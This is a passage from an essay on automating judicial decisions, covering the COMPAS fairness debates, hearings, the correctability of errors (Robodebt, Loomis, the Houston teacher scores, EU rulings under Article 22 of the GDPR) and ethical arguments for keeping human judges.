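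The identity also does not justify every gap a tool may have. It shows that some imbalance was unavoidable in Broward County, where the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, but not that it had to be 45% against 23%. Those base rates also count arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend but were not caught.

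### Ten years of argument about the right measure

The dispute continues. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the choice of base rate as one of two main statistical criticisms of claims that COMPAS is biased. Philosophers mostly argue about which measure, if any, captures what fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the question. The principle could mean that people who will behave alike should get the same score, which supports ProPublica, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, which supports Northpointe.

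Brian Hedden defends calibration within groups as the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires. An example shows the appeal of his view. Suppose that half of one group have a 60% risk of reoffending and half have a 20% risk, while everyone in a second group has a 40% risk. Both groups have a base rate of 40%, and the score gives each person's risk correctly. A court that flags everyone above 50% will flag a third of the people in the first group who would not reoffend, and nobody in the second group. The groups' error rates differ widely, yet it is hard to say who has been treated unfairly.

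Calibration also has critics. Lily Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups at once, so an imperfect score calibrated for black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people. COMPAS, for example, is miscalibrated by sex. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

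Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because they think a decision-maker should care equally about each group. They treat a difference in that ratio as initial evidence of unfairness. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants. Its errors were therefore more often too harsh for black defendants and more often too lenient for white defendants.

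Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, regards all such measures as diagnostics at best. They may alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but a tool should not have to satisfy them. This seems the most useful view for a court, partly because the harm of a false positive depends on what the court does next. The difference between 30% and 13% is grave if a flag means jail, but minor if it means a text message with the hearing date, because a harmless person loses almost nothing by receiving one.

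### Judging the individual and not the category

Narayanan also asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A defendant could still object that his score is based on what other people did. If he has a good reason to return to court, he may resent being jailed because others of his age and with similar records did not return. His complaint is about what the court owes him, regardless of how it treats anyone else. Eric Loomis made a version of this objection when he challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing in Wisconsin.

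The usual reply, from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, is that the demand to be judged as an individual is a demand that the decision-maker consider more of the relevant facts. The textbook chapter explains this with car insurance. An insurer charges more to cover a red sports car because such cars have more accidents. A skilled driver protests that she is nothing like the other owners, so the insurer fits a device that records how she drives and lowers her premium. Even this seemingly individual treatment relies on generalisation, because the insurer can interpret her recording only by comparing it with those of other drivers. Judges generalise in the same way. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job is relying on a belief about people with steady jobs, probably drawn from fewer cases than a risk score and never written down.

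The reply works well against the idea that statistics are unfair in themselves, but it covers only predictions. The general failure rate of boilers cannot establish whether the plumber's repair to one boiler failed within a week. The reply also leaves open who may supply the further facts. Schauer allows decision-makers to stop collecting information when the burden of collecting it outweighs its value. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* answers that people can often volunteer a relevant fact with almost no effort, and that an automated process may have no way to accept it.

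Using more facts about a person can also widen the gap between groups. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score in ProPublica's analysis. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged defendants, after adjusting for criminal record and other factors. Taking age into account makes a prediction more individual, but black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, so it also raises their scores more on average. People can't control their age either. If courts should hold people responsible only for what they can control, age is a poor reason for jailing someone, however well it predicts reoffending.

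A judge who has more information won't necessarily use it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges seemed to pick up relevant details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case reports. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little. The sample is small, but it suggests that judging the individual is a skill that some judges lack even though they claim to have it.

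### A real hearing

Many of the facts that set one person apart from others become known only because that person mentions them. This is one reason for the old legal rule that a court must hear both sides. The rule requires both that each side has a chance to speak and that whoever decides can understand an unexpected point and change the ruling because of it.

Software with fixed inputs fails this test. The textbook chapter describes an American system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee. Any official who had met the applicant would have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question. The program could not detect this, so it applied its rule correctly to a misleading fact.

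Language models weaken this objection, since they can read whatever a litigant writes and ask her about it. The customer in the plumber's claim could explain in her own words that the boiler failed while she was away and that a neighbour saw the leak. It is less certain that a model would weigh her account properly, given that Ho and Martin misled one about a precedent. If a system is easily swayed, both parties can state their case, but the more confident one may benefit most.

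Hearings can also make decisions less consistent. A judge who meets the parties learns things that the papers omit, but also notices their manner and appearance, and may be tired by the afternoon. Two customers with identical invoices and identical leaks might receive the same deduction on paper but different ones after a hearing, because the judge found one of them more likeable. A hearing may mostly add irrelevant influences like these if the papers already contain everything that matters. But when the parties disagree about what happened, a court that refuses to hear them makes its decisions more consistent by ignoring differences between cases that might have changed the outcome.

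### Experiments on perceived fairness

Most participants in studies of automated judging prefer a human judge, though not for every task. Barysė and Sarel (*Algorithms in the court*, 2023) surveyed 269 Lithuanians in May and June 2021, about a fifth of them legal professionals and just over half with some experience of court. The survey divided a judge's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. For each stage, respondents chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases.

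For gathering information, 40% chose the middle level, at which a computer collects and filters material and highlights what is relevant. Only 17% to 21% chose that level for each of the other three stages, where the most popular answer was a low level of automation. Preferences did not differ significantly among those three stages. Lawyers differed from everyone else mainly over carrying out the decision, where they wanted less automation by a further 0.29 points on the five-point scale, a small difference. The general pattern seems more informative, which is that people would let a computer gather the information but want a human to take over after that.

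The survey was exploratory, and its respondents came from Facebook groups, a legal news site and personal contacts, so they may not represent Lithuanians generally. On average, they reported knowing little about legal technology. The question was about fair verdicts, so answers may reflect views on machines' accuracy as much as views on fair procedure.

Two other studies that Barysė and Sarel summarise used short fictional scenarios. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about predictive policing, school admissions and refugees. Their participants rated fully algorithmic decisions least fair, but also rated purely human ones somewhat unfair. They preferred decisions that combined the two, with humans playing a large part. Yalcin and colleagues found that online participants trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones.

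*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports the experiments that bear most directly on hearings. Participants also thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than proceedings before a human. Granting a hearing before the AI, or making its decision easier to interpret, narrowed the gap, and in some conditions participants considered the AI's procedure no less fair than a human's. The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs that a human would be more accurate and thorough, and much less from doubts about whether the litigant had been able to speak or the judge had understood. If so, part of the public's preference for human judges rests on a factual belief that better machines could disprove. All these researchers collected their answers before chatbots were in common use, and the belief may already have weakened.

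Such studies can help a court predict whether people will accept a new procedure and which features would make it more acceptable. They are less useful for predicting how a losing party would react, because participants judged imagined cases in which they had nothing at stake. Narayanan observes that discrimination readily triggers people's moral intuitions, while equally serious faults, such as having no way to challenge a decision, often don't.

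## Correctability: finding and undoing wrong decisions

A court can hear both sides fully and still get the case wrong. Correctability is the chance that someone will find and fix the mistake, both in that case and in later ones. It depends less on the program that made the decision than on the procedures for handling errors, such as who hears complaints and whether anyone fixes the program.

A decision can be explainable, contestable or audited without being correctable. Suppose a machine orders the customer in the plumber's claim to pay the full £900 because it failed to read her photograph of the leak. If the system is explainable, she can find out that the photograph played no part, but that is little use if she has nowhere to complain. If the order is contestable, she can in practice challenge it and make someone reconsider it. An appeal judge might then cut her bill to £600, yet the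 program would still fail to read other people's photographs. In a technical audit, specialists test the program on many cases and may discover the fault even if no litigant has complained. But the audit does not reopen her case unless a court acts on it.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) also distinguishes contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse, a person's ability to change a model's output by changing facts about herself. A rejected borrower might learn that she would have qualified with £2,000 more income. That helps if the rejection was right, but not if the lender recorded her income wrongly. The paper analyses 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but generally treated it as a way to protect individuals that needs the same processes as a challenge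 to a human decision. Most were academics or companies, so their submissions may not reflect the views of the people most affected by such decisions.

### What a working challenge needs

The customer must first learn of the order against her in time to challenge it. She needs reasons specific to her case, because she can't learn from a general leaflet on how the system weighs evidence that it missed the photograph. (A court may also owe her reasons as a matter of respect, which is a separate argument.) She or her expert needs access to the data and to enough of the method to test the result. Someone independent of the system and its operator, with the power to change the order, must then consider her challenge. Finally, the challenge must not take more money, time or worry than she can bear, which for a £300 dispute can't be much.

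If any of these five conditions fails, the error stands. If each condition held for 80% of people, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Access to the method is little use without the time and expertise to examine it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence in the United States about challenging forensic software, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. The interviewees described secretive developers, judges and jurors who trusted the software uncritically, and a shortage of money, time and experts willing to help. The paper cites a report that some public defenders in New Orleans had to handle about 19,000 minor cases a year, which left seven minutes for each client.

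Several of the interviewees also said that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the software's evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine it closely. Withdrawing the evidence may help that defendant, but it also keeps any fault in the software from being found, so the same program can still be used against the next defendant.

### How correction changes the accuracy comparison

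A more accurate system can leave more people with wrong decisions than a less accurate one if its errors are harder to correct. Ignoring mistakes made on appeal for the moment:

final error = first error × (1 − share challenged × share corrected)

The share challenged is the proportion of wrong decisions that someone challenges, and the share corrected is the proportion of those challenges that succeed. The table applies the formula to 10,000 cases using invented rates.

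| | Human process | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 1,000 (10%) | 700 (7%) |
| Wrong and challenged | 500 (half) | 70 (a tenth) |
| Corrected | 400 (80% of those) | 35 (half of those) |
| Still wrong | 600 (6%) | 665 (6.65%) |

The machine makes 300 fewer errors at first, but 65 more remain after correction. The operator could close that gap by reducing the model's initial error rate to about 6.3%, or by getting people to challenge 29% of wrong decisions instead of 10%. The second option might take only a clearer letter and a form with no fee.

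People might challenge a machine's decisions more often than a judge's, since most participants in the fairness experiments preferred human judges. A low rate of challenges is plausible where people cannot see what went wrong, but a court would have to measure it.

Appeals also turn some right decisions into wrong ones, which the formula leaves out. Suppose people challenge 20% of the human process's right decisions and 4% of the machine's, and reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the challenged decisions in each group. That adds 90 errors to the human total and about 19 to the machine's. The machine then has slightly fewer errors again, with 684 against 690 for the human process.

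The formula also counts a correction that takes two years the same as one that takes a day, although a defendant who wins an appeal after serving his sentence has gained little. It does not show who gets the corrections. If most successful challengers have lawyers, the remaining errors will fall mainly on people without lawyers. Some errors go unchallenged because the only person who knows about them gained from them, such as a claimant who receives too much in benefits.

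### One fault in thousands of cases

An error rate does not show whether the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose 100 judges decide 10,000 claims and wrongly reject 700, some because a judge misread a date and others because a judge was tired. A program might also wrongly reject 700, but all because, for example, it counts any gift from a relative as income. Its errors would then all fall on people who received such gifts. A claimant whom one judge wrongly rejected might have succeeded before another, but a claimant whom the program wrongly rejected would lose every time, including on appeal if the reviewer used the same software.

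This uniformity also makes the fault easier to find. If each of the 700 had only a 1% chance of challenging the decision, the chance of at least one challenge would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. Testers can also run a program on made-up cases and vary one fact at a time, which is how Posner and Saran found that GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the parties' home state. One repair then fixes every future case, whereas correcting the same fault in 100 judges would take much longer. If the court has kept good records, it can also list the past cases that need reopening.

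But someone has to recognise that a single successful challenge points to a wider fault, and then act on it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials failed to do this for years.

Robodebt made administrative rather than judicial decisions, using only arithmetic. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and automatically issued debt notices. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of $26,000. Averaging would credit her with $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She could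 have reported her earnings honestly and still received a debt notice. The scheme wrongly assumed that she had earned the same amount all year, even though the tax figure and the division were correct.

According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, several of whom took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. Many recipients were unable to dispute the debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. It also describes how official markers of vulnerability lapsed from their files.

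Some people did appeal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of remarks by a minister in a later government, cites the inquiry's count of at least 424 cases in which the tribunal ruled against averaging. That is about one ruling for every 900 people from whom the scheme wrongly took money.

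The department neither appealed against Carney's decisions nor followed their reasoning in other cases. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the rulings public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out, so not appealing spared the government embarrassment. The official who had managed the appeals branch told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, but her branch had 400 people, which works out to about 33 decisions each.

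Officials stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero. A single decision could cancel them all because they shared the same fault. People able to appeal could contest their debts earlier, but for a long time each successful appeal corrected only one person's debt. A court that automates a class of decisions therefore needs a rule requiring the system's operator to check, after each successful appeal, whether the same fault has affected anyone else.

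### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

The fault in Robodebt was simple enough for a tribunal member to identify. When the method is secret, a fault may be invisible to everyone outside the company that built the system.

Eric Loomis objected to the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing partly because he could not check it. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years of initial confinement and five of supervision.

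Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court still found no violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Loomis could check 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could also use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong, and he and the judge had seen the same report.

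That protects a defendant against only some errors. If a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have spotted it. If Northpointe had given arrests the wrong weight, the score could be wrong even if every answer in the report was right, and neither Loomis nor the judge would know. A judge has to give reasons that an appeal court can examine, although nobody can inspect how the judge weighed the facts. The COMPAS report gave a bar chart instead of reasons.

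The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor when judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including warnings that the tool's method is secret and that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

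A warning that scores may be wrong does not help a judge tell whether a particular one is. The duty to give independent reasons is a better safeguard, though it did not help Loomis. His sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had done so. If the judge was right, any error in the score was harmless. However, the main evidence is his own account, and people do not always know what influenced them.

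A year later, teachers in Houston had more success. Between 2011 and 2015, the city's school district rated many of them with a program from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores.

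Even a known error might have gone uncorrected. The district told teachers that correcting one person's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' reports. A court that scored litigants by comparing them with one another could face the same difficulty.

The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and a description of the laboratory's general methods was not an adequate substitute. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. That remedy is a good answer to the objection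 that a right to check would put software companies out of business.

The ruling only allowed the teachers' procedural claim to proceed towards trial. Smith rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were too biased and unstable to be a rational way of judging teachers, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On his reading, the constitution may tolerate a rather inaccurate score but not one that the person affected cannot check.

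Smith described the score in *Loomis* as a "non-determinative factor", whereas a teacher in Houston could lose her job because of a low score alone. This difference makes the two decisions compatible in principle, but it also makes a person's right to check a score depend on how heavily an official relied on it, which outsiders can seldom observe.

### Explanations under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The German credit agency SCHUFA sends credit scores to lenders, who then decide whether to lend. In almost all cases, a low score led to a refusal. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal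 had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score. The lender could not have explained it either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates it.

By the same reasoning, a machine that formally only advises a judge might come under Article 22 if the judge nearly always follows its advice. This is an inference, because the case concerned lending. If it holds, whether a machine counts as advising or deciding would depend on what judges do in practice. Article 22 would still allow automated court decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. According to the court, the safeguards must include at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to challenge the decision.

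*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the explanation a person needs to use that right. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form she could understand. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

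If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a rule in such cases. This is better than the position in Wisconsin because someone outside the company can examine the method. However, CK would still struggle to argue about material that only the court had seen.

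Telling people how different data would have changed the result also has limits. CK might learn that she would have passed with a different address, which is useful for recourse but doesn't show whether her address deserved any weight. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract through such a slow process. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the assessor had failed to give her a proper explanation, but the European ruling came more than five years later and still left a court in Vienna to apply it.

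### The argument from finality

CK could at least take a company's decision to court. Vos argues that judicial decisions differ from those of governments and companies because they are "the end of the road". But he also points out that a machine's ruling is not the end of the road if people can still appeal to a human judge, and that many will then ask why machines should not take routine decisions.

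A right of appeal answers the argument only if people can and do use it. In the invented example, nobody challenged 90% of the machine's wrong decisions, so those decisions were final. The kind of appeal also matters. Vos notes that appeal courts do not reverse a judge merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. That restraint makes sense when the first judge has heard the witnesses. If a machine decided from written documents alone, an appeal court that deferred to it in the same way would leave many of its factual errors uncorrected. The losing party would need a fresh decision from someone willing to reconsider the facts, which would cost more than an ordinary appeal and use up some of the savings from automation.

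The finality of the last decision is also a weaker reason for having a human make it than it first appears. Nobody corrects the last decider's errors, so the final error rate is that decider's own. If errors were all that mattered, the more accurate decider should go last, and that might be the machine.

A better reason for a human judge is that she will probably make different mistakes from the machine whose ruling she reviews, so she can catch some that a second copy of the machine would repeat. The last reviewer's errors need to be independent of the first decider's, and a human judge is the obvious candidate, provided she does more than approve the machine's ruling. A separately built machine might also work, although two systems trained on similar texts could share many faults. Whether litigants have a claim to a human judge regardless of error rates is an ethical question.

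### Correcting the law itself

Courts correct the law as well as individual rulings. When a rule comes to look unjust, judges may narrow it, find exceptions to it or eventually overrule it. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, warn that automation could make such corrections rarer. Human judges change their minds as they age and live through events, and new judges with different experience replace them. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that the US Supreme Court shifted its views after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the public learned of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A machine might keep applying a rule the same way until someone deliberately changed it.

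They also foresee pressure to rewrite the law to make it easier for machines to apply. Some traditional definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", for example, and a legislature might find it convenient to substitute something easier to measure. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning rules into code gives them a new kind of permanence, even in systems that keep humans involved. She sees this as a further barrier to change in common law systems, which already tend to keep existing rules.

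When a supreme court overrules a precedent, engineers could in principle update every machine that decides cases within days, while some judges might resist for years. Discovering that a rule needs to change is harder. Suppose a doctrine decides 1,000 cases a year, and in one case in 200 the judge refuses to apply it and explains why. Appeal courts then have about five reasoned objections a year to consider, which they would lose if a machine that always applied the doctrine replaced the judges.

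Losing parties could still appeal and argue that the law is wrong, so the risk that automation freezes legal doctrine depends largely on how easily rulings can be challenged. The risk is greatest where appeals are rare or the appeal court relies on the same system. It is small in cases where the only question is whether someone has paid a bill.

As one safeguard, Re and Solow-Niederman discuss giving automated processes expiry dates and deciding in advance how to measure their success. A court that wanted to keep using an automated process would then have to reconsider the rules built into it periodically. They acknowledge that people also need the law to be predictable, and that frequent revision makes it less so.

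## Ethical criteria and the case for a human judge

Ethicality requires that a procedure respect basic moral standards, whatever results it gives. Suppose a machine sentences burglars more accurately than any judge, treats similar burglars alike and allows each of them a cheap, effective appeal. A burglar who loses his appeal might still object that no machine should have sent him to prison. If he is right, the procedure fails the requirement of ethicality.

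Some of these standards apply equally to humans and machines. Tricking the customer in the boiler case into admitting the debt would be wrong whether a human or a machine did it, so the rule against trickery gives a court no reason to prefer a human judge. Justifying a human judge for the burglar requires a standard that a machine violates simply because it is a machine.

### Reasons that someone can answer for

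One possible criterion is based on the duty to explain. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) quotes Frederick Schauer's view that giving someone reasons shows respect and opens a conversation. The case for a human judge also needs the premise that reasons show respect only if somebody believes them and can answer for them. Similarly, a condolence letter written by a bank's software conveys no sympathy, however well worded, because the widow who receives it knows that nobody at the bank is sorry.

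A plan for ruling on unemployment benefits in Nevada is a good test of that premise. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim and provide its analysis. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it or revise it if they didn't, in which case the state agency would investigate the discrepancy.

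A claimant who lost would thus receive reasons under a referee's name, but the referee might never have compared her account with her employer's and so might be unable to tell her why the employer was believed. The referee would also have to give reasons for departing from the machine's recommendation but not for following it. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, reports a similar warning from UNESCO that judges might end up writing reasons to justify not following the system rather than to explain the decision.

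Huq doubts that the demand for reasons can support a right to a human decision. Officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case or a trial judge overrules an objection. He also thinks that a machine's decisions rest on reasons that people supplied when they chose its goal, its data and the features it uses. Because the designers fixed those reasons in advance, officials may find it harder to adjust them to suit a particular person.

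This is a good reply to the complaint that machines are arbitrary, but it does not help the claimant in Nevada. She wants to know why her own account failed, and the designers knew nothing about her. A language model could give her an answer specific to her case, but that answer might only be plausible text written to fit the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection to predicted judgments applies here too, since a valid judgment has to rest on its rationales.

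A court could instead make a named official answerable for everything the system issues. That would work for a parking fine, because the official can look at the photograph of the car and check the amount in a minute. But to defend a ruling about which witness to believe, the official would have to hear the evidence and decide the case again. The argument from reasons therefore applies to decisions that require weighing evidence or values, but not to those that anyone can check against a record.

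### Role-reversibility

A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be tried under it herself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility and argue that it matters morally. It gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes a verdict an act of self-rule, since the people who impose the law are also subject to it. A machine cannot change places with a defendant, because prison would mean nothing to it. On this view, it should not judge him even if it would judge him better. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots can also be defendants.

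In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end could be to stop judges from imposing harsh treatment that they will never face themselves. Human judges exempt from the criminal law might well become careless or cruel, but a machine has no class of its own to favour, so its exemption would not be dangerous in the same way.

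Deportation is a difficult case for role-reversibility even when all the judges are human. A state generally can't deport its own citizens, so a judge who is a citizen can order a removal that she could never face. If role-reversibility is a strict requirement, she is as unqualified as a machine, and only foreigners should decide deportations. One could reply that she might have been born elsewhere, but this reduces the requirement to being able to imagine herself in the other person's place. If imagining that adds nothing to the ruling, it is hard to see why the person facing deportation should care about it.

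The idea seems most persuasive in criminal trials, especially jury trials, which are Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example. It has little force in a dispute between two companies, since a human judge couldn't change places with a company either. A judge could change places with a motorist who parked on a yellow line, but this matters little because the motorist faces only a small fine.

### Mercy and moral judgment

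Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later gave a more definite account of the purpose of role-reversibility. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* argues that it makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. In a lecture summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Brennan-Marquez explains that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and goes beyond what legal rules can fully explain. The lecture concludes more cautiously that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice.

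Suppose a woman pleads guilty to fraud and would normally go to prison for two years. Before the sentencing hearing, her only son dies. Her guilt and the harm to her victims are unchanged, but a judge might suspend the sentence out of compassion. A programmer could add a rule that takes a year off for bereavement, but the woman would then be entitled to the reduction, so it would no longer be mercy.

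This explains why a fixed-rule program cannot be merciful, but a language model could read about the funeral and recommend a suspended sentence without a rule about bereavement. Anyone who denies that this is mercy must hold that mercy depends on what happens in the mind of whoever grants it. Vos takes roughly this view. He thinks machines cannot show mercy because they cannot have human emotions or even empathy. He may be right about the concept, but the woman goes home whether or not the decision counts as mercy, and she might not care whether the court felt anything.

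Huq makes a different objection, that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. Mercy is also increasingly rare in criminal justice, and he sees no reason to begin reviving it with algorithms. His first point is weaker than it looks, because a defendant could claim a judge who is able to be merciful without claiming mercy itself. Similarly, someone who buys a raffle ticket has no right to the prize, but can fairly complain if the organiser never put a prize in the draw. But Huq also notes that an official can sometimes show mercy after a machine has made its decision. If so, a human with the power to reduce sentences would satisfy the defendant's claim, and the machine could still set the initial sentence.

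Judges who have the discretion to show mercy can also use it to show favouritism. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Huq cites studies in which sentencing differences between judges rose sharply afterwards, so that a defendant could get an extra six months merely because his case went to a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. He accepts that a disparity does not by itself show that a system is flawed. Still, a court that keeps human judges for the sake of mercy ought to record who receives it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the judges are showing mercy or favouritism.

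Mercy is also out of place in many civil cases. A state that reduces a punishment gives up only its own claim, but if a judge lets the boiler customer off £600 out of pity, the plumber loses that money. The argument from mercy therefore supports a human role in sentencing, and perhaps in deciding how quickly a debtor must pay, but not in working out what one person owes another. A council official could cancel the parking fine for a driver who was rushing to hospital, so mercy there does not require a judge.

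Courts make moral judgments about more than mercy. They may have to decide what is best for a child, or whether rehabilitation matters more than retribution for a particular offender. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he thinks that many questions in civil and criminal cases have an ethical component, and that machines are unsuited to deciding such questions now and for the foreseeable future. His reason is that machine learning predicts outcomes from past data, and predicting an outcome doesn't show what ought to happen.

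Huq wrote this in 2020, before chatbots could discuss ethics at length, so his technical reason is weaker now. But the models still disagree with each other, as their conflicting advice on breaking contracts showed. Satterthwaite warns that a seemingly neutral tool could impose one theory of justice on a court, covertly or by accident. Judges disagree about morality too, and some probably reason about it less well than the best models. The case for leaving such questions to judges may depend less on their moral insight than on their legal authority to decide them.

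### Public authority

A legal judgment, however good, binds people only if its author holds an office to which the law gives the power to decide. If a retired judge read the papers in the boiler case and wrote a flawless judgment, the customer could ignore it, but a serving judge's judgment would bind her even if it were worse. The argument from authority is that only someone who holds such an office may use the state's power against a person, and that a machine cannot hold office because it can't take on duties or be responsible for neglecting them.

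The main difficulty is that a legislature could authorise a machine's rulings by statute, and Vos assumes that some will. He remembers a school debate about whether cameras could ever enforce speed limits, in which most people thought the public would never accept them. People now take speed cameras for granted. An arbitrator's authority is even easier to transfer to a machine, because it comes largely from the parties' agreement. If two companies freely choose a machine to settle their contract dispute, neither can complain much afterwards that it was not a public official.

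Authority is therefore better understood as a condition that automation must meet than as an objection to it. The condition applies to every binding decision, including a parking fine, but some decisions meet it far more easily. A statute can set the amount of the fine, so the machine only has to establish whether the car was there. For burglary, a statute usually leaves the judge a wide range of sentences, and whoever trains the sentencing model will influence where in that range its sentences fall. The legislature may have approved the use of the model without approving, or even knowing about, the choices made in training it.

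Satterthwaite sees a danger both from companies that keep their methods secret and from governments that want more control over judges. She reports that AI tools in China monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives the judges an incentive to conform to the model. She recommends that judges decide which tools their courts adopt. This would help keep ministers from controlling the choice, but judges usually can't find out how a supplier's training has affected a model, so they would also need independent technical advice.

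### Doubts about a right to a human decision

Even if each of these arguments has some force, it doesn't follow that everyone has a right to a human judge. Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none of them is sufficient: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and the wider effects on society.

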